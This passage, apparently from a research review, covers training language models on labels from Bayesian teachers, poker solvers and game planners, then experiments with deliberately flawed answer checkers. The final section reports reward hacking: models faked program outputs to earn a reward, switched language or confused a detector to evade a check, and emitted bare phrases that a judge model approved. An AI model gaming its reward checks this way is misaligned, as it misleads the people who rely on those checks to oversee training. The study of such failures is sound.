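A control experiment shows that not just any errors would have helped. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40% of them with a random wrong flight, which roughly matches the teacher's error rate over the five rounds. Accuracy reached only 45%. Random errors shrink majorities, as the flipped labels did earlier. Here they would cut A's lead over B from 20 points to 8, so a learner would need about six times as many examples to detect that lead.

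If this were the whole explanation, more data should close the gap. A language model trained to predict the next word estimates how likely each continuation is, as *Everything Is Prediction* explains, so with enough correct answers it should learn the 50–30–20 split and choose A. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement with larger training sets. They don't give separate results for the two kinds of label, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

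Another possible cause is that an assistant trained on correct answers never sees a correction in training, because the user always confirms its recommendation. In the test, the assistant is often wrong and has to learn from messages such as "I prefer Flight 2". Assistants trained on the Bayesian model's guesses saw thousands of these corrections. The control with random errors doesn't test this explanation separately, because it added corrections and made the labels less accurate at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the Bayesian model's guesses in the conversation but train the assistant to predict what the user chose.

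### When the teacher's assumptions are false

The guesses discussed so far come from a formal model that is essentially correct about its users. Qiu and colleagues also tried two wrong priors. One was Gemma's prior before training, which was that users don't care much about most features but would like fewer stops. The other was the reverse. Language models trained on guesses from these priors reached 71% and 66%, compared with 76% under the correct prior. Both results were still better than the 61% reached by training on correct answers.

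A wrong prior is a mild form of misspecification, though, because evidence can correct it. However high a probability the teacher initially assigns to a preference for expensive flights, a single choice between flights that differ only in price can rule that preference out. The reported accuracies also don't show which mistakes the students made. A student trained on guesses from the reversed prior might have kept recommending flights with extra stops, or it might have learned less.

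The teacher's assumption that users never make mistakes is more dangerous. If someone who likes cheap flights accidentally clicks on an expensive one, the teacher can permanently rule out that person's real preferences. A teacher that allowed for a 10% chance of error could recover. If it were comparing only two hypotheses and each choice were between two flights, the odds after one mistake and four normal choices would be 9³, or 729 to 1, in favour of the correct hypothesis.

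*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bayesian teacher's accuracy fell from 81% with consistent users to 68% when one of the user's earlier choices was random, and to 42% when three were. Qiu and colleagues found that the Gemma student was more robust than its teacher when users made 10% to 60% of their choices against their own preferences.

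The simulated users in training were perfectly consistent, as the teacher assumed, so the assumption produced no wrong labels. The student had to extrapolate to inconsistent users, and its extrapolation happened to be better than the teacher's rule. This result therefore doesn't show that a student can correct a modelling error that has affected its labels. Testing whether students learn this error would require running the strict teacher on inconsistent users and training a student on the results.

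### Real people as users

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their preferences for the four features and then chose flights in five rounds. They chose the flight their own ratings implied only 60% of the time. The Bayesian model and all the trained language models were less accurate with these people than with simulated users. The language models trained on the Bayesian model's guesses were still more accurate than those trained on correct answers, and more accurate than the Bayesian model.

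Some of the mismatch probably comes from inattention, and some may come from the linear utility function, which can't represent a preference for something in the middle. Suppose three otherwise identical flights leave at 6:00 am, 10:48 am and 10:00 pm. A positive weight on departure time favours the last flight, and a negative weight favours the first. If the user picks the 10:48 flight, only a weight of zero fits, which would mean the user doesn't care when they leave, and departure time stops affecting the teacher's guesses. If the teacher allowed for errors, it would at least settle on the closest linear fit, the pseudo-true value described earlier. The experiment can't separate this problem from inattention, because nobody asked the participants why they made their choices.

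There is better evidence that students learned a different false assumption, that people are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. This was true of the simulated users, but most of the participants wanted cheap flights. When Qiu and colleagues tested the models on choices derived from the participants' ratings, untrained Gemma was the most accurate at the start but became less accurate over the rounds, and the Bayesian teacher's student ended up best. Training had apparently replaced a useful expectation about travellers with one suited to the simulation.

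Training on correct answers would not have prevented this, because both training sets used the same 624 equally common users. With simulated users, untrained Gemma did worse the further a user's tastes were from its prior, but this pattern disappeared after either kind of training.

### Does the student acquire the teacher's beliefs?

A student can copy recommendations without representing the beliefs that produced them, so Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for those beliefs inside the fine-tuned Gemma models. The student of the Bayesian teacher made the same recommendation as its teacher 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the student of correct answers. When it disagreed with the teacher, it also stayed closer to the teacher's ranking, giving an average probability of 52% to the teacher's second choice and 17% to the third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other student.

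They then trained linear probes, simple formulas for predicting a quantity from a network's internal activations, to estimate the teacher's belief about the user's weight on each feature. Going into the final round, the KL divergence between the teacher's belief and the probe's estimate was 0.25 for the student trained on the Bayesian teacher's guesses and 0.40 for the student trained on correct answers. A probe that treated all weights as equally likely would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Both students' activations therefore contained information about the user's preferences, with more in the student trained on the teacher's guesses.

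A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the next experiment changed the activations. For each preference, such as liking cheap flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from the 500 conversations where the teacher was most confident of it. They blended this average into the activations of other conversations and checked whether the student's recommendation matched the one the teacher would make if it held that belief. The Bayesian teacher's student responded correctly 77% of the time and the other student 52%, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. Blending in a random pattern had almost no effect.

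That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the student trained on correct answers, because the researchers chose which layers and words to change based on what worked for the other student. But an analysis without interventions supports the same conclusion. The researchers used an ordinary program to calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had read. For the Bayesian teacher's student, the program's choices matched the teacher's 86% of the time, barely more than the student's own 84%. For the student trained on correct answers, the program raised agreement with the teacher from 69% to 78%, so that student had information about the user that it didn't apply when choosing flights.

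A student model's recommendations may not match the preferences it reports for a user. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate each user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from the ratings. Training on the teacher's guesses raised the accuracy of these calculated recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma, but only from 34% to 36% for Qwen, although Qwen's direct recommendations improved a great deal. When they instead trained Gemma only to state the teacher's estimates of users' preferences, its calculated recommendations were right 79% of the time, but its direct recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training Gemma on both the guesses and the estimates brought these figures to 79% and 78%.

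These experiments concern beliefs about a particular user, which change during the conversation. They don't test whether a student also learns the teacher's fixed assumptions, such as that tastes are linear. One could test this by showing the student a user who always leaves in mid-morning and checking what it infers about that user's preferred departure times.

### Writing the belief down

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, gave the student a harder job, because it had to choose its own questions. Their Bayesian teacher asks whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. It worked on three puzzles:

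- finding the outputs of three hidden logic circuits with 18 queries
- recommending a film after ten questions about which of two films the user prefers
- guessing a secret five-letter word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the teacher's conversations in two formats. One contained only the teacher's questions and final answers. The other added a "belief scratchpad", which gives the teacher's current belief before each action, and the student learns to write it too.

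| | Untrained | Actions only | With scratchpad | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films: best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The scratchpad hardly mattered for the circuits, where the answers to the queries make up most of the solution, but it made a big difference for films. An ideal calculation from the action-only student's own questions would have found the best film 30.5% of the time. The student itself found it only 8.5% of the time, even when it received the teacher's questions and answers. It had learned to ask useful questions but not to work out a recommendation from the replies.

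A scratchpad may also make a modelling error easier to learn. If the teacher wrongly infers that a user is indifferent to departure times, the training text will contain both that inference and the recommendations that follow from it. Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma items similarly included the 28% cooperation rate that their agent later reproduced. But a person can read a scratchpad and spot the mistake.

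### A better model can be a worse teacher

Li and colleagues compared their circuit teacher, which uses an approximation, with one that calculates its beliefs exactly. Both teachers solved every puzzle, but among action-only students, the exact teacher's student solved 64.3% and the approximate teacher's solved 92.0%. With scratchpads, the exact teacher's student solved 84.0% and the approximate teacher's solved 92.7%.

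The exact teacher's student mostly asked good questions. In 89 of its 107 failures, it had gathered enough information to determine the circuits but gave the wrong solution. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher's choices between equally good questions were harder to predict, since the student's prediction error on new conversations was twice as high. That can't be the full explanation, because with scratchpads the exact teacher's conversations were easier to predict and its student still did worse. Predictability is also not enough to make a teacher useful, since Llama 3.1 70B was the easiest teacher to predict, but it solved 0.2% of the training puzzles and its student solved none of the test puzzles.

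Chance may account for part of the gap, since each student comes from a single training run. Two of the action-only word students happened to have identical training data and settings, yet they differed by 3.8 attempts on average. On films, the more exact teacher produced the better student, with 40.9% against 34.5%. The circuit result shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee usefulness, but it's a weak reason to prefer approximate models. Qiu and colleagues' comparison is more reliable evidence, with three models and three training runs for each. The models learned less from a teacher that was always right about the user than from one that was right 81% of the time at best.

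### A small flaw and a missing lesson

The film teacher's false assumption is roughly the opposite of the flight teacher's. Its simulated users always give the same answer to the same question, but the teacher treats their answers as partly random. If film A is worth 0.05 more to the user than film B, the teacher calculates a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.05/0.1)), or about 62%, that the user will choose A. Under this assumption, repeating a question would provide new information. The teacher wasted 6% of its turns on pairs it had already asked about, mostly among the last four questions.

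Its students repeated themselves much more, on 51% of turns without a scratchpad and 30% with one. Results from the other film teachers suggest that the students weren't amplifying their teacher's modelling error. A teacher that asked random questions repeated only 2% of them, but its students repeated about 80%. A more exact teacher also repeated about 2%, and its students repeated 4%. All these teachers assumed noisy answers, so that assumption can't explain why their students differed so much. A student trained on random questions can't learn to predict the next one. It probably gives the same question a slightly higher probability than the rest each time, and the test always used its most likely output.

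In the word puzzle, the student can fail even when every label is right. In 9 of 400 runs, about 2%, the scratchpad student never found the word, which raised its average from 2.5 attempts to 3.4. In seven of these runs, it wrongly crossed the secret word off its list of candidates and then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The teacher never makes this mistake, so its conversations contain no examples of noticing and correcting it.

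### How far the skill carries over

Qiu and colleagues found that training on flights also improved results on hotels and online shopping. On hotels, models trained on the Bayesian model's guesses reached 59% to 66% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 48% to 56% for models trained on correct answers and 36% to 41% for models without this training. On shopping, where products have written descriptions and no simple Bayesian solution exists, models trained on the guesses reached 69% to 73%, compared with 61% to 66% for those trained on correct answers and 43% to 59% for those without training. Training on shopping itself gave 81% to 84%.

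Li and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained students on two of their puzzles and tested them on the third. The circuit success rate stayed at zero, average attempts at the word puzzle went from 30.6 to 30.0, and success at recommending the best film rose from 2.2% to 2.8%. Training on the other puzzles made the model's questions about circuits worse. They gathered enough information to determine the circuit in 46% of cases before training and 5% after.

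The two results are compatible if the students learned a procedure for one family of tasks. In the flight, hotel and shopping tasks, the student infers a user's tastes from choices over five rounds, and the user reveals the right answer after each recommendation. Li and colleagues' puzzles differ in what is hidden, what the student can ask and how it must calculate the answer. Their students also had to choose the questions, unlike Qiu and colleagues' students.

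van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference", but that is a stronger claim than the shopping results support. Students of correct answers improved at shopping too, and for Qwen the difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant. Learning to pay attention to what the user chose may explain much of the gain.

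If students apply a learned procedure to new tasks, they could repeat its mistakes there too. A student that had learned to treat people who prefer a middling value of a feature as indifferent to that feature might do the same with hotels, where distance from the city centre is one of the features. A guest who wants to stay near the centre but not in it would be a good test.

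## Players trained on equilibrium strategies, against opponents who depart from them

The Bayesian teacher assumed that its users never made mistakes. An equilibrium solver makes a similar assumption about opponents, because each strategy it finds is a best reply to players who also follow the equilibrium. In one class of games, though, a player who relies on this assumption does no worse when it is false.

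The games in this section are two-player and zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If Ann plays her equilibrium strategy and Bob switches away from his, Bob can't gain by switching, because otherwise it wouldn't be an equilibrium. Ann therefore does at least as well on average as she would have if Bob hadn't switched. In a fair game, such as two-player poker with alternating seats, a player who follows the equilibrium exactly will not lose on average to any opponent.

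A strategy that avoids losing on average doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every round.

The guarantee also disappears with more players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. "Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are both equilibria, because anyone who switches alone loses two points. A player trained in a group that settled on heads will lose two points a round in a group that settled on tails, even though all three players have learned an equilibrium strategy perfectly.

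### A bet that solvers rarely make

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Players bet before the first three public cards appear (the flop), after the flop, and after each of the last two cards. They measure results in big blinds (one big blind is the minimum bet), and a strong professional wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

In *POKERBENCH*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B on 110,000 poker situations labelled with a solver's action. On 11,000 test situations, the fine-tuned model matched the solver's action and bet size 78.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4. Versions of the fine-tuned model with higher scores also played better. The final version beat two versions saved earlier in training by 25 and 51 big blinds per 100 hands, over 50,000 hands each.

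But Llama lost to GPT-4 by 22.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 1,000 hands. Llama came out ahead in hands that ended before the flop, where it raised more often, and in those that reached the last card. GPT-4 won its money in hands that ended between those two points, partly with donk bets. The player who raised last before the flop normally has the stronger range of possible hands, so an opponent who acts first will usually check and let the raiser bet. A donk bet is when that opponent bets instead of checking. GPT-4 did this in 15 of the 60 hands where it could, and won all 15.

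Zhuang and colleagues explain that their data assume equilibrium play from both sides. Equilibrium players rarely make donk bets, so Llama had seen few replies to them. This explanation is plausible, and the solver's labels could still have been correct. A complete equilibrium strategy includes replies to donk bets, and those replies must be good enough to make the bets unprofitable. The equilibrium assumption caused the problem by keeping most of these situations out of the training data. Lu and colleagues' self-interested agent probably had a similar problem, because its training items included too few games where defecting first was right.

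The match is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the better player. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a match between two poker programs in which the margin of error was 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands after 150,000 hands. If results varied as much, the margin after 1,000 hands would be √150 times as large, or about 50. Llama and GPT-4 played with half as much money per hand, which makes results less variable, but even a margin of 25 would be larger than the reported loss.

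The 15 wins in a row are harder to attribute to luck. A run like that would happen about once in 200 attempts if donk bets normally won 70% of the time, and about once in 28 if they won 80%. But the researchers found the pattern by searching the game logs after the loss, so it needs to be tested on new games.

### What majority labels leave out

Llama's training also removed part of the equilibrium strategy, because Zhuang and colleagues kept only situations where the solver chose one action more than half the time and used that action as the label.

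Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and one round of betting left. Ann has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and she can bet 5 chips or check. Bob always has a hand in between. In equilibrium, Ann bets all her unbeatable hands and bluffs with a third of her worthless ones, and Bob calls two-thirds of her bets. Ann collects 6.67 chips per hand on average. But she usually checks her worthless hands, so a student trained to copy her most common action with each hand never bluffs. An opponent who notices this can fold whenever the student bets, which lowers the student's average to 5 chips.

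This may help explain why Llama played too passively. On the flop and the fourth card, it bet or raised 0.31 times per round, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues' poker training, described earlier, avoids the problem by using the solver's full proportions as the target. Zhuang and colleagues did not train a version that way, so the cause of Llama's passivity remains uncertain.

The match also had only two players, while the training situations came from six-player poker. Good players enter many more pots when they face only one opponent. An error from this source would be a true modelling error, since even an agent that copied the labels perfectly would be playing a strategy for a different game.

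Zhuang and colleagues point out that a strategy can be closer to equilibrium than its opponent's and still lose. In their example, one player always plays rock and the other plays rock and scissors equally often. An ideal opponent would win an average of one point per round against the first player but only half a point against the second. Yet when the two play each other, the always-rock player wins an average of half a point per round. They also write that equilibrium play is enough to beat any imperfect strategy. This is too strong, because the always-rock player could break even against it.

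### Labelling the positions that equilibrium players avoid

One remedy is to have the solver play against an opponent that doesn't follow the equilibrium, and record the solver's actions. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a random opponent in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* They collected 400,000 labelled positions from two simpler games, Leduc hold'em (which uses a six-card deck) and limit Texas hold'em (which fixes the bet sizes). They then used this data to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its action matched the solver's. The resulting system, ToolPoker, can also query the solver while it plays.

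The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games of Leduc against each of four programs. CFR+ is an equilibrium solver, and the other three are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

| Player | v. NFSP | v. DQN | v. DMC | v. CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −57.5 | −93.0 | −73.0 | −68.5 |
| Qwen, trained on solver signals, no solver during play | −37.0 | −64.5 | −43.5 | −34.0 |
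| ToolPoker | +11.5 | +18.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22.0 | −24.0 |

ToolPoker seems to have succeeded mainly because it had access to the solver, which can calculate a reply to a strange bet even if nothing like it appeared in training. Its success doesn't show that labelling unusual positions solved the problem. Like ToolPoker, the Qwen model in the second row trained on positions from games against a random opponent, though with a different reward, and it lost to all four programs.

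Access to the solver wasn't enough by itself. When Dai and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action, ToolPoker lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ and 72 to DMC, almost as many as the untrained model. Even the full system sometimes described the position to the solver incorrectly, or received the right action and then took a different one.

GPT-4.1-mini won more than three times as many chips as ToolPoker from NFSP and DQN, but lost more to the equilibrium solver. These results are consistent with ToolPoker playing safely and GPT-4.1-mini exploiting weak opponents, though 100 games is a small sample. ToolPoker's labels could not have taught it to exploit anyone, because they recorded the equilibrium reply to the random opponent's actions rather than the most profitable one. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that learns to exploit several kinds of flawed player in Leduc and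 an even smaller game, while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies.

A version of ToolPoker retrained for three players also beat GPT-4.1-mini and untrained Qwen, although the equilibrium guarantee no longer applied. Winning without the guarantee is not unusual in poker, where each player mostly competes against all the others and has little to gain from an ally. Dai and colleagues expect the system to cope with human mistakes too, because the solver needs only the current position, but they have not tested it against people.

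### What a near-perfect opponent can't detect

Provost and colleagues built a public test in which models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that closely approximates an equilibrium. Each language model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the luck from the results. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 had the best result, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than twice the 65 that a player loses by folding whenever possible.

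Later results were better. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a results table from May, lists a loss equivalent to 13.2 for GPT-5.5. The loss falls to 5.7 when the model uses the method from *PokerSkill* (2026), in which rules written by human experts narrow its choices to reasonable actions. That method uses no solver labels or training, so a developer may not need either to make a language model play respectable poker.

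Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes, which lose money even against a perfect opponent, from frequency mistakes, which are reasonable actions taken too often or too rarely. Their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent.

Ann makes a frequency mistake by never bluffing. If Bob keeps calling two-thirds of her bets, she still collects 6.67 chips per hand, so her results look perfect. GPT-5.3 has a similar weakness. It re-raises an opening raise only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The benchmark would also barely test Llama's trouble with donk bets, because an opponent that plays close to equilibrium rarely makes them.

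Contests between language models can reward a player for noticing its opponents' habits. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a poker tournament in which models have to adapt to their opponents' styles. But a player's ranking then depends on which opponents are in the tournament.

### When the other player is a partner

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't hurt an equilibrium player, but in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake can hurt both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for the best joint result, 8 points, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

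Researchers tested the idea in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they serve. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another learned to cooperate with a model of human play, trained on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Each of 60 people then played with one type of agent in five kitchens.

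The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. The self-trained agents had learned habits that suited only partners like themselves. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in a particular direction and bumped into people until the people gave way.

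These agents were not trained on solver labels, but a solver that planned both cooks' moves also did very well with a copy of itself and badly with an imitation of a human, partly because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as it did. Giving the planner a model of the human helped only if the model was exactly right. With a slightly different model, the planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Replacing the assumption of perfect play with data about people can therefore introduce a new modelling error.

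Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work makes it more plausible that variety in training can produce much of the benefit. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents to handle several different ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with such an agent than with an expert human partner. An agent following the ordinary self-play convention behaved well in only half of the situations where conventions differ. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with imitations of human players. The researchers also tested it with 73 people.

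Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the partners also vary in the preferences people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. If agents train only for points, they all make onion soup, however differently they divide the work. A person who dislikes onions may prefer to make tomato soup anyway, and an agent trained with those partners spoils the person's plan. The person's taste is an omitted variable, and adding more partners who make onion soup wouldn't reveal it.

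### Seven players and several equilibria

The board game Diplomacy combines competition with a need for allies. Seven players fight for control of Europe and write down their moves at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Diplomacy is zero-sum, but the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply because there are seven players.

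*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. On every turn, DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium over a sample of possible moves and trained its networks to match the result. Its labels therefore came from a model that improved as it played.

In a two-player version, DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, but it was far from a true equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play. The guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, so an approximation can beat the best humans and still have large weaknesses.

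In the seven-player version of Diplomacy, an equal share of the score is 14.3%. One DORA agent playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA had apparently learned an equilibrium that worked well with copies of itself but that SearchBot didn't share. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did poorly against each other, with a single agent scoring 3% or 7.5% against six copies of the other version. This is probably partly because an attack and the move supporting it must match exactly, so two allies who choose sensible moves but expect different plans will fail.

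A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed what the solver was looking for. Each player's utility now included a penalty for departing from human play:

utility = expected score − λ × KL(strategy, human imitation)

KL is the divergence used earlier to compare beliefs, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With enough planning, the probability of a move becomes proportional to

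τ × e^(Q/λ)

where τ is how often the imitation of human players would make the move and Q is its expected score. Suppose people choose a bold move 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, but the bold move scores 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the planner chooses the bold move 11% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always.

The new agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values, so some follow human habits closely and others play mainly for score. On most turns it uses a very small λ for its own moves, so it looks for a strong reply to somewhat human-like play.

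In a tournament with 62 human participants, each of four agents played 50 games, with six people in every game:

| Agent | How it was trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | With a penalty for departing from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but expecting some players to depart further | 26% |
| BRBot | To beat an imitation of human players | 23% |
| DORA | By self-play, without human games | 13% |

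The standard error was 4 percentage points for the first three and 3 for DORA. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is fairly convincing, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. However, Diplodocus did much better than BRBot in a larger test against other programs, with 28% or 29% to 18%.

Starting from an imitation of human play wasn't enough. In the test against programs, an agent that started this way but then learned freely by self-play scored 15%. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. The penalty kept Diplodocus close to human conventions throughout training, so it could improve without drifting to an equilibrium that nobody else played.

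### Reading a disposition from a contest

A contest can reveal habits that a fixed test misses, because the players create the positions. Zhuang and colleagues saw that Llama might struggle with donk bets only when it played an opponent that often made them. The 11,000 questions in their benchmark had not revealed this.

The score is a less reliable guide to an agent's disposition, because it also depends on the other players. The same DORA, with the same strategy, looks weak as a lone player among six SearchBots and almost unbeatable as one of six DORAs. People can also hide an agent's faults by working around them, so a rigid agent may get a respectable score. In Overcooked, people learned to keep out of the self-trained agents' way, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the differences between agents were smaller with real people than in simulation.

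A loss is also not enough to show what the player has learned. Llama might fold too often only to donk bets, because it had hardly seen any, or it might fold too often to every kind of bet. One could test this by keeping the cards and the pot the same, changing only who raised before the flop (and so whether the bet is a donk bet), and comparing how often Llama and the solver fold. A bet of 5 chips into a pot of 10 makes an immediate profit, even with worthless cards, if the other player folds more than a third of the time. If Llama folded too often only to donk bets, training it on more of those positions might fix the problem. If it folded too often to all bets, the majority labels would be a more likely cause.

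Even that test would cover only poker. The experiments on poker, Overcooked and Diplomacy measured how agents play. They did not check whether training on a competitive game makes an agent more suspicious in a negotiation or less willing to help a stranger. One could give Llama the same prisoner's dilemmas and bargaining problems before and after its poker training. A control model trained on as many poker questions, but with shuffled answers, would show whether any change came from the solver's strategy or just from the fine-tuning.

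## Experiments that put deliberate errors in the training signal

Researchers have compared right and wrong training signals, but mostly on arithmetic, code and everyday advice. These experiments don't use economic models, so they are less direct evidence about solvers than the work on prisoner's dilemmas or poker. But because the researchers chose the errors, they could train one model with an error and an identical one without it, then attribute the difference in behaviour to the error. Most studies of model-computed labels use a single formal model, with no corrected version for comparison.

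### Planted mistakes in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and scores it 1 or 0. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A correct checker is easy to write for this task, so they could add known errors to the checker used in training and still measure how often the model was right. They trained two open models for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of its group of four.

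| What the checker got wrong | Qwen3 1.7B: correct after training | OLMo 3 7B: correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approved a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approved answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
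| Approved any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approved any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. Accuracy was lower than with the correct checker at first and then approached it, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind with a checker that rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting right answers by rule also did little harm, because the models could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

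Approving wrong answers by rule did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer scored 1 by about step 50. If all four answers to a question score the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them, so accuracy levelled off. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly, but the scores did little to favour better reasoning. When the checker rewarded "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, and accuracy collapsed.

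The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This approved fewer wrong answers at first than accepting them on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the trained model towards guessing too high or too low. A formal model that leaves out a cost also errs in one direction.

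How often the model already used the approved phrase, and whether answers containing it tended to be right, predicted the damage better. About 60 more runs tested this, each with a different three-word phrase. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of OLMo's answers before training and tended to go with wrong ones. Approving it taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" was as strongly associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 6% of answers. The model never adopted it, and accuracy reached 89%.

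The effect also depended on how consistently the checker made the mistake. When it approved "python" answers only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the mistake at all. The reason may be that a useless answer approved with probability p earns an average reward of p, while an ordinary answer earns its chance of being right. Once ordinary answers are right more than half the time, they earn more than useless answers that are approved half the time. If a solver is wrong about every case of some type, it rewards the same error every time, so ordinary answers to those cases can never earn more.

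The experiment covers one task with errors the researchers wrote by hand, though a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. Similar failures occur with checkers that nobody broke on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, a language model served as the checker and tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. The model being trained learned to output just the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

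### How much random error a learner can take

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, had predicted that random mistakes would mostly cause delay. Let J be the share of right answers that the checker approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. In their simplified account of this kind of training, the proportion of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

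where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Only J can be negative. If it is above zero, wrong answers die out, and the errors affect only how long that takes. If it is below zero, wrong answers take over, and at exactly zero nothing changes systematically. Their runs on programming tasks with a small Qwen model showed the predicted switch at zero.

But J is an average over all cases, so it can hide a systematic error. Suppose a solver picks the wrong one of two options in 10% of cases, and a checker approves only answers that match the solver's. Overall, the checker approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.8. In the cases that the solver gets wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and approves every wrong one, so J is −1. If the student can recognise those cases, the same equation predicts that it will learn the wrong answer in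 them and the right answer everywhere else.

Even for random errors, the prediction holds only roughly. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the scores flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct scores. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In runs with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. A developer with a limited budget may therefore never see the recovery that the theory predicts.

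Another study in their review replaced the reference answers with mistakes that the model itself had made. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Like a solver's errors, these were consistent for each question, but they followed no obvious rule that the model could apply to other questions. The small loss from training entirely on wrong answers is still surprising.

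### Improvement from random rewards
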